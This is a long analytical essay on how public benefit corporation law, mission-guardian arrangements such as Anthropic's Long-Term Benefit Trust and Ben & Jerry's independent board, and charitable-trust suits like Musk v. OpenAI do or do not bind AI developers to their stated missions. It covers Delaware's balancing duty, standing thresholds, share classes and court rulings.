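Suppose the board of an AI company that is a PBC has to decide whether to release a model whose safety tests gave worrying but ambiguous results. The board reads the results, hears from safety and sales staff, and votes to delay the release for six months, which costs the company $5 billion in revenue. That decision satisfies section 365. If the board had instead voted on the same evidence to release the model at once, because it thought the model's medical uses outweighed the danger, that would very probably satisfy section 365 too. A plaintiff would have a realistic case only if the directors had not looked at the test results, had a personal interest in the outcome,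 or had chosen something that no sensible person could defend.

Owning the company's stock does not count as a personal interest for this purpose unless it would also create a conflict in an ordinary company. A director with $1 billion in shares can therefore vote for a profitable release and still be "disinterested". Technology companies often pay directors in stock, so without this rule almost every decision could be challenged. But under the rule, the most obvious financial pressure on directors does not weaken their legal protection.

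Section 365 also limits what a successful plaintiff could win. Delaware companies may adopt a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not by itself count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. This rule has applied automatically since 2020; before then, a PBC had to opt into it. A judge could still order the board to reconsider a decision, or block the decision.

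Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so an AI developer could measure its benefit to humanity by the number of dangerous capabilities it had tested for, or by the number of people who use its chatbot, which would rise with sales.

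The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this. Experts told ABC News that the arrangements Anthropic described before its stock-market listing give it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

### The model act

Most other states based their laws on a model act promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies businesses for their social and environmental performance. Individual states have changed parts of it, so the table gives the model's terms rather than any one state's.

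| | Delaware | Model act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific public benefit | A material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole; specific benefits are optional |
| Directors' duty | Balance three sets of interests | Consider the effects on a list of groups, including employees, customers and the community |
| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | To stockholders and the public, every year, using a standard set by an outside body |
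| Who may sue over the benefit | Stockholders with a large enough holding | The company, a director, stockholders with 2% of the shares, 5% owners of a parent company, and anyone else named in the articles or bylaws |
| Damages for failing to produce the benefit | Directors without a conflict are usually protected | None |
| Vote needed to leave the form | The ordinary majority | Two-thirds of each class of shares |

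The model act allows claims over a company's public benefit only in a suit it calls a "benefit enforcement proceeding." A plaintiff who wins can obtain a court order, but the company does not owe damages for failing to pursue or create a public benefit. The bar on damages has some justification, because society's loss would be hard to calculate and, without the bar, a company that promised to help the environment might face larger claims than a competitor that promised nothing.

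The drawback is that lawyers who work for a share of the damages have nothing to collect, so plaintiffs need someone willing to pay for the case on principle, as donors such as Adele Smithers did in the charity disputes.

The model act gives directors a clearer right to sue than Delaware does, and it lets a company give that right to others. For example, an AI developer could name an independent safety organization in its articles. Without such a provision, the intended beneficiaries cannot sue under the model act either.

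### What it takes to sue in Delaware

Stockholders in an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. H2O, a collection of online law casebooks, notes that section 367 sets a minimum for PBCs. Plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

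A 2% stake in a valuable private company is expensive. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in 2026. If all shares are worth the same, 2% would cost about $17 billion. Few investors have that much in one company, and those who do generally want a return on it. The OpenAI Foundation would qualify, but it appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them without going to court.

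Anthropic was in the same position until it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts its value at $965 billion in its last private funding round, in May, and about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price.

| Company | Approximate value | Minimum joint holding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group, as a private company | $852 billion | $17 billion |
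| Anthropic in May 2026, before its listing | $965 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at its offering price | $1.5 trillion | $2 million |
| A listed PBC worth $50 million | $50 million | $1 million |

The listing therefore cut the minimum holding from about $19 billion to $2 million, or from one-fiftieth of the company to roughly one part in 750,000. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so plaintiffs would need about 20,600 shares, or twice as many if the price halved. They can pool their holdings, so 200 people with $10,000 each could meet the threshold. Many pension funds could meet it alone, as could a wealthy individual who cares about AI safety.

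Section 367 keeps the other rules for derivative suits, including the rule that plaintiffs must have owned stock at the time of the conduct they challenge. An advocacy group that wanted to be able to challenge Anthropic's future releases would therefore have to buy shares beforehand and keep them. It would normally also have to ask the board to bring the claim before suing, or explain why asking would be pointless.

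Since 2020, plaintiffs have been unable to avoid the threshold by presenting the claim as their own instead of the company's. In the 2017 Delaware Code, the section was headed "Derivative suits", which left some doubt about whether it covered other kinds of action. It now covers "any other type of action" to enforce the duty to balance.

The threshold does not apply to other claims. A stockholder with a single share could still sue if a director sold the company a building at an inflated price. If a listed AI developer made a materially false statement about its safety tests and the share price fell when the truth came out, investors could also sue for their losses under the usual rules of federal securities law, whatever the size of their holdings. Because such a suit would be about the false statement, a company that openly said it was cutting its tests would face little risk of one.

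Stockholders who want more profit can also sue under section 367. One of the three interests directors must balance is the stockholders' own money, so investors with $2 million in shares could argue that a PBC had given up too much revenue for safety. They would face the same obstacle as the advocacy group, because section 365 protects cautious directors as well as ambitious ones. But investors who lost money because of a decision have a stronger motive to sue than people who think it harmed humanity, so a listing may well bring more pressure from investors who want profit.

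### Almost no court decisions

Thirteen years after Delaware created the PBC, courts have said very little about the balancing duty. There is no well-known decision, in Delaware or under the model act, in which a court found that directors had breached the duty or ordered a company to do more for its stated benefit, and there may be none at all. ABC News describes the form as "uncharted territory" for companies that may be worth trillions of dollars.

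The lack of cases doesn't show that benefit corporations keep their promises. Most are small private companies whose founders own much of the stock, so the people with enough shares to sue are often the ones running the company. None of the few listed PBCs, which include the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, has had to make a decision as contentious as whether to release a dangerous AI model. Even a stockholder with a strong complaint would have to spend heavily to win an order that might only require the directors to reconsider.

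A first case would probably depend on how the directors made their decision. A judge could rely on the board's minutes, as Fried did in Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat. A PBC board that discussed its public benefit for an hour and then chose profit would be much safer than one that had never discussed it, because the second board would have difficulty showing that its decision was informed.

### Whether companies publish their reports

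Under the model act, outsiders cannot sue, so the yearly report is the public's main source of information. Many companies seem to have ignored the reporting requirement, at least at first. In the mid-2010s, law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports of early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had produced one.

Murray's count covered the first years of benefit corporations, when many were tiny and some owners may not have known about the duty to report. It may not represent large companies with legal departments, but it does show that little happens to a company that fails to report. In most states no official checks, and the stockholders of a small company seldom complain. In Minnesota, however, a company that does not file can lose its benefit status, though this penalty deters only companies that want to keep that status.

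Outsiders could not make a similar count for Delaware, where PBCs may keep their statements private. A listed PBC's statement is unlikely to stay secret because it goes to thousands of stockholders, but the company can still choose standards that make it look good.

### How a company leaves the form

A company becomes a PBC, or stops being one, by amending its certificate of incorporation. When Delaware introduced the form, an ordinary company needed the votes of 90% of its shares to become a PBC, and stockholders who had not voted for the change could demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a court. A PBC then needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to give up the status.

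The legislature reduced the 90% requirement to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 it removed the special votes for adopting and dropping PBC status, along with the buyout right. The board now proposes an amendment, which a majority of the voting shares must approve unless the company's certificate requires a larger vote. The 2020 change made it easier for established companies to adopt the form. Veeva, for example, had been listed as an ordinary company since 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. But the change also made the commitment easier to drop.

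Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit corporation status in Nevada. It had incorporated there in 2023 to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment", the general purpose in the model act. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported at the time that xAI would have to publish a yearly report on its public impact.

xAI had ended its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation by May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI over OpenAI's commitment to its own mission. The change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in 2025. xAI has since merged with the rocket maker SpaceX. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had also changed its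 name.

Giving up benefit corporation status was easier for xAI than giving up charitable status would have been for a charity. xAI did not have to pay anything to charity or ask an attorney general for permission, because the public has no claim on a benefit corporation's assets like the one it had on the assets of Blue Cross of California.

Delaware does now forbid a nonprofit corporation without stock to merge with a PBC (Section 363). The OpenAI Foundation therefore could not merge into OpenAI Group and leave its assets with the stockholders.

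A company that wants its commitment to last can write a higher voting requirement into its certificate or give someone outside management a say. Anthropic, for example, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

### Permission without compulsion

The best argument for the benefit corporation is that it frees directors who already want to do the right thing. If Anthropic's board decided to withhold a profitable model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, it could give that as its reason. It would not have to claim that the decision would raise profits in the long run, or worry that an honest email about the company's motives would make it lose a lawsuit. It could also turn down a buyer it considered reckless, even if the buyer offered a very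 high price.

A purpose in a PBC's charter also has more legal weight than a slogan. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto did not legally bind the company. A PBC's directors have a legal duty to consider the stated benefit, which could help a director persuade the board to spend more time on safety, even if nobody sues.

One reply is that ordinary directors already have much of this freedom, since courts accept almost any plausible business reason. An AI developer could usually justify caution by saying that a disaster would ruin its reputation. The benefit corporation form adds most in the rare cases where the conflict with profit is plain, such as a takeover bid, but those may be the most important decisions. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether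 American developers would loosen their safeguards as they lose customers to Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

The main argument against benefit corporations is that nobody outside the company can make the directors use the freedom the form gives them. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, published by the research group AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation. Lévesque argues that all three have similar public-spirited missions but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

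The comparison suggests that legal form, if it matters at all, matters much less than the pressure to raise money. That would be unsurprising, because the PBC statute removes a legal reason for directors to favor profit but leaves the commercial reasons. Still, three companies are too few to show that legal form makes no difference. They compete for the same customers and investors, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary corporation.

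The two arguments are compatible because both follow from section 365. A court that will not punish directors for sacrificing revenue to safety will not punish them for sacrificing safety to revenue either. If the statute protected directors less, investors could more easily challenge a board for being too careful. What a PBC does for the public depends mostly on its directors, whom the stockholders choose in most companies.

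## Mission guardians set up by contract or trust

Founders who do not want stockholders alone to choose a company's directors can give some of that power to a separate body whose job is to protect the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the members of such a body "mission guardians". (Jesse Fried is a Harvard law professor, not the judge in the Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat case.)

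Guardians get their powers from a contract, a special class of shares or a trust document. The aim is for the guardians to decide what the mission requires, so that a court only has to enforce their right to decide. A judge would struggle to tell whether a new AI model benefits humanity. But if a company's charter lets the guardians elect four of seven directors and the chief executive refuses to seat one of them, the judge only has to read the charter.

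Fried and Reiter know of only three companies in which guardians could override profit-seeking investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with the investors' interests: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission-driven bodies also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no profit-seeking investors. The Hershey Company does, but the paper treats the interests of its controlling trust as closely aligned with those of the investors.

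### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive politics when the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement gave the subsidiary its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever controlled financial and operational matters.

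The line between the two was hard to draw, because where to sell ice cream is an operational decision that can also be a moral one. For about two decades, Unilever and the independent directors settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of its Israeli licensee, because they objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank.

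Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week after the announcement and by more than a fifth over six months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), and several US states sold Unilever holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Other things could have moved the share price over six months, so the dispute may explain only part of the longer fall.

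The licensee, Avi Zinger, could renew his license only with Ben & Jerry's consent. Unilever avoided this requirement in 2022 by selling him the Ben & Jerry's brand and trademark rights in Israel, so he no longer needed a license. Ben & Jerry's objected. Its board voted five to two to sue, and in July it asked a federal court in Manhattan to block the sale. It argued that the founders had insisted on "explicit language" in the merger agreement to protect the brand, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever replied that the same agreement gave it primary responsibility for financial and operational decisions.

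In August Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the sale. Ben & Jerry's had argued that customers might confuse Zinger's products with its own, but Just Food reported that Carter found this "too speculative". He therefore did not have to decide whether the sale was a matter of business or mission, or whether selling ice cream in the West Bank was wrong.

The parties settled that December, and the directors got the opposite of what they had wanted. Zinger said his agreement had not changed and that he would keep selling throughout Israel and the West Bank, according to The Algemeiner's *Unilever Resolves Litigation With Ben & Jerry's Independent Board Over Israel Dispute* (2022).

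### The suit of 2024 and the end of the old board

The directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had four times stopped Ben & Jerry's from publicly calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if the company issued such a statement (Fortune, 2024). They later added a claim that a Unilever executive had barred a post because it mentioned Donald Trump by name (Fortune, 2025). The post, planned for the days before his second inauguration, dealt with the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change. The directors also accused Unilever of forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily.

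Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September 2025 after 47 years, saying that Unilever had stifled the company's independence (Chapman 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits*). In December, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake.

Soon after the change of owner, a new nine-year term limit, applied retroactively, removed Mittal and two other directors from the independent board. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The directors argued that this broke the merger agreement. Magnum replied that they had become "ineligible" and that it had acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

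This dispute led to two more. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a nonprofit that the company had funded, joined the suit after the funding stopped (McQuiston, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Mittal sued separately for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving. Magnum has since described her as "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

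### What the judges decided and what they avoided

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the main suit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he did so because, under the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the foundation had a right to sue on the company's behalf. He also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant.

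| Question | What the court did |
|---|---|
| Could Unilever sell the Israeli rights without the board's consent? | Refused to block the sale in 2022; the parties settled before a final ruling |
| Did Unilever wrongly silence Ben & Jerry's? | Dismissed most of the claims about how the company operates |
| Did the parent wrongly appoint and remove directors? | Held that the directors and the foundation could not sue over this on the company's behalf |
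| Could the parent impose new eligibility rules on directors? | Let the directors' challenge continue |
| Did Unilever fail to pay $4.5 million that it promised in the 2022 settlement? | Let the claims continue; the directors may sue on their own behalf |

A court can decide the claims about payments without a theory of social justice. Unilever allegedly owed $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers, and a court can find out whether it paid. The challenge to the eligibility rules is a contract dispute. No judge in either lawsuit ruled on what the social mission required.

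But if Castel read the merger agreement correctly, its drafters left a serious gap by giving the independent directors authority over the mission without a general right to sue in the company's name. Ben & Jerry's could presumably still sue, but its remaining directors had links to the companies it would be suing. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the case was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with," and the ruling leaves that decision mostly to Magnum.

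### Too strong or too weak?

The usual worry is that guardians will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can reward them for serving such an open-ended mission well, and investors cannot replace those who serve it badly, so guardians may hurt both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk".

Its second example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. Most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

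Ben & Jerry's is only partly an example of guardians with too much power. The directors could embarrass Unilever around the world with an announcement, but they could not stop it from selling Zinger the rights or, later, keep their own seats. A founder might conclude that guardians need better-drafted rights, including the right to sue, rather than that guardians are a bad idea. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two failures to go on and that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked well enough for two decades. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

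According to the paper, a company can reduce this risk with a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Fried told Gioino that guardians who know they can be dismissed will push the company in their direction but back off before they go too far. The drawback, as the paper acknowledges, is that such guardians are much less able to protect society, since they may also back off when protecting the mission matters most. Fried and Reiter present Anthropic as the only one of the three companies with a kill switch.

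### Anthropic's shares and directors

Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gets its power from a special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing on the stock market, describes five classes of stock. Two carry a financial stake in the company, and the other three exist mainly to assign votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
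|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

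In 2023, the trust's designers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), it now elects four of seven, although one of those four seats needs a further approval. The general vote fills the other three, and the founders can decide it without anyone else's support. If most of the founders still at the company cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, which would give public investors a real say for the first time.

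The right to elect most of a board does not guarantee a trust a majority at every meeting. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer who posts as loops, describes the board in early October 2026, shortly before the listing. One of the trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

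Anthropic's S-1 denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it and replace directors who disagreed, but they could not block the release themselves. If they learned of the plan a day before the release, replacing directors might take too long.

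### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five positions, and the sitting trustees fill a vacancy by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The arrangement resembles the old one at Ben & Jerry's, except that the trustees must seek reappointment from their colleagues every year.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the rules insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Recent appointments include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance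 body but not an AI safety body. This could matter in a dispute about a model's dangerous abilities, because trustees without technical knowledge would rely on the company's staff for information.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers allowed three ways to change it, one of which bypasses the trustees if a large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and justifies it by saying that the trust is an experiment. Before November 2025, one route required 75% of a defined part of the voting power that excluded the trust's own shares, and another required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock.

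*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this provision early on, pointing out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. It was still unpublished in early October 2026, when loops called for the release of both the agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could elect. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

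The September 2026 charter gave stockholders no way to overrule the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes, so loops inferred that the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement.

The listing seems to have changed who holds the kill switch. In June, Fried described it as a power of investors. But since November the founders have held 50.1% of the general vote, so public stockholders cannot outvote them. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

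If that is right, outside investors have less power over the trust than Fried assumed, and the people the trust is supposed to check have more. Founders and employees may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but they also own a lot of stock and would object if the trustees tried to stop a project they had spent years on. Employees can have power even without a special class of shares. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped force the board to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to quit.

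### Who can sue if the trustees do nothing

An attorney general can enforce a charitable trust. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to carry out a purpose and has no named beneficiaries, and its purpose is the same as the company's. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough.

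Neither the company nor its stockholders are likely to sue the trustees for doing too little. The company's directors would have to approve a suit by the company, and the trustees choose most of those directors. Stockholders with large, long-standing holdings generally want a return on their money and would be more likely to complain that the trustees had interfered too much. Someone who bought $2 million of shares on the open market might be able to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance its three sets of interests, but would not necessarily have a right to sue the trustees.

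Even with the right plaintiff, a suit over the trustees' inaction would require a judge to decide what humanity's long-term benefit demands, a question the trust was supposed to keep out of court. If the plaintiff claimed that the trustees should have removed a director for neglecting that benefit, the trustees could answer that they had considered the matter and disagreed. By contrast, if Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trustees had elected, a judge could settle the dispute by reading the charter.

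### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Scholars who doubt that guardians can stay independent usually give financial reasons. Fried and Reiter cite several who expect a company's mission to weaken because the company needs capital and relies on partners and on employees paid in stock. Two of them, Levine Schnur and Ofir, describe the influence of public-interest directors at companies such as OpenAI as "largely symbolic".

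Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. Several of its suppliers are also stockholders. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Even a trustee with no financial interest in the company would have to consider whether Anthropic could pay its bills.

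Competition adds to the pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it will not slow down alone because that would do no good unless the whole industry did the same. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that competitors without guardians would rush to take whatever opportunities a guarded company gave up.

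This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it leaves open whether trustees who disagreed with it could bring about a pause. On that question, Anthropic relies on the trust's structure. The S-1 describes an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees", and in announcing Bernanke's appointment Anthropic called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trustees have real power over who sits on the board. No conflict between them and the founders has become public, so it is unknown whether the trustees would use that power against the founders, or whether the founders and employees would accept the result.

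### What an attorney general can reach

No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general has no special authority over its mission or its assets. The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably does not give an attorney general that authority either. A charitable trust must have only charitable purposes, and this trust shares the purpose of a company that must also consider its stockholders' financial interests.

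An attorney general can still enforce the laws that apply to any business. If Anthropic told customers that it had tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons when it had not, a state could sue it for deceiving consumers. A 2025 California law also requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties. In an extreme case, Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers, much as New York did with the sugar company in 1890.

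Each of these routes requires a false statement, a broken rule or a serious abuse. If Anthropic's directors openly decided to spend less on safety and more on growth, complied with every statute and told investors the truth, an attorney general who thought this was bad for humanity would have no claim based on the mission alone.

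## Musk v. OpenAI

In August 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning the mission he had helped to fund. No private person has gone further in trying to enforce an AI developer's purpose. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he had to sue as a donor rather than as a director. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, allowed this, and the case went to trial in April 2026, but Musk lost because he had sued too late.

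### The gifts and the promises

Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and September 2020, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (published by FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling that sets out the undisputed facts. This included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent. An earlier ruling put his total contribution above $44 million.

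Musk gave this money to OpenAI through intermediaries. The first gifts went through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later gifts came from donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can recommend which charities receive it.

Musk said he gave to OpenAI on the condition that it be open source and remain a nonprofit. No gift agreement contained these terms, so he relied on emails. In June 2015, for example, Altman described his plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Other emails were much vaguer. In one, Musk congratulated his co-founders on a great beginning and said he liked the odds.

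An exchange in September 2017 helped Musk more. The founders had realized they would need far more capital than donors could supply. The other three seemed to favor a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow". On September 20 he told them either to leave and start something of their own or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would pay nothing more until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board.

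Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained during the case, are less reassuring. In November 2017 he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying for the offices, at a cost of just under $10 million. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion under a January 2023 deal.

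### What Musk asked for

By November 2024 the complaint contained 26 claims. Zilis and Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined as plaintiffs. The defendants included California's attorney general, because he had not responded to Musk's efforts to make him a plaintiff. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers divided the case so that the claims about Musk's gifts would come first and the antitrust claims later.

Three claims reached the jury. First, Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-making business. Second, he claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept the benefit of his money without honoring the understanding on which he gave it. Third, he claimed that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach.

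Musk wanted the court to change OpenAI's corporate structure and remove Altman and Brockman, and he said any damages should go to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Sending damages to the nonprofit resembles the attorney-general cases, in which leaders repay the charity. But Musk's claim was far larger than the sum in any of those cases, at $150 billion according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

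### The refused injunction

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case was pending. A plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win, that he would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that fairness between the parties favors him, and that the order would serve the public interest.

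Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2025. In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she accepted that the last three factors would favor Musk if his gifts had created a trust. OpenAI's founding certificate disclaimed private gain, and she thought that using money the public had subsidized through tax deductions to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause irreparable harm.

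But Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", which fell short of probable success. She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had solicited the gifts on these terms. However, there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. Three weeks before the ruling, he had also offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. Gonzalez Rogers did not need to rely on the offer, but she observed that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

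The judge dismissed a separate claim of self-dealing because California's statute limits who can bring one. Neither Musk nor Zilis was a current director, officer or member of OpenAI, and the attorney general had not answered their request to sue as relators. Zilis served on the board until March 2023, two months after the $10 billion Microsoft deal, and might have qualified if she had sued before leaving.

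Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, thought the ruling was better for Musk than the denied injunction suggested. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), he took the judge to mean that there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. She offered Musk an early trial on the trust claim.

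### Standing and the purpose of the gifts

OpenAI next asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters. The judge must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the other side. Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request on January 15, 2026. She found that Musk's case deserved a trial but did not decide whether he was right.

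OpenAI (2025) first argued that Musk lacked standing because he "did not make the cash donations" himself. It relied on a case in which a donor sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. The Ninth Circuit had held that the donor could not sue because the fees had not taken away any right he had kept. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk's case differed in three ways: he was suing the charity that received the money rather than the fund, he had used his right to recommend OpenAI, and he said he had attached conditions to his donations, which the earlier donor had not done. Nobody could name an occasion when an intermediary had failed to pass on Musk's money. She reasoned that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's standing, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

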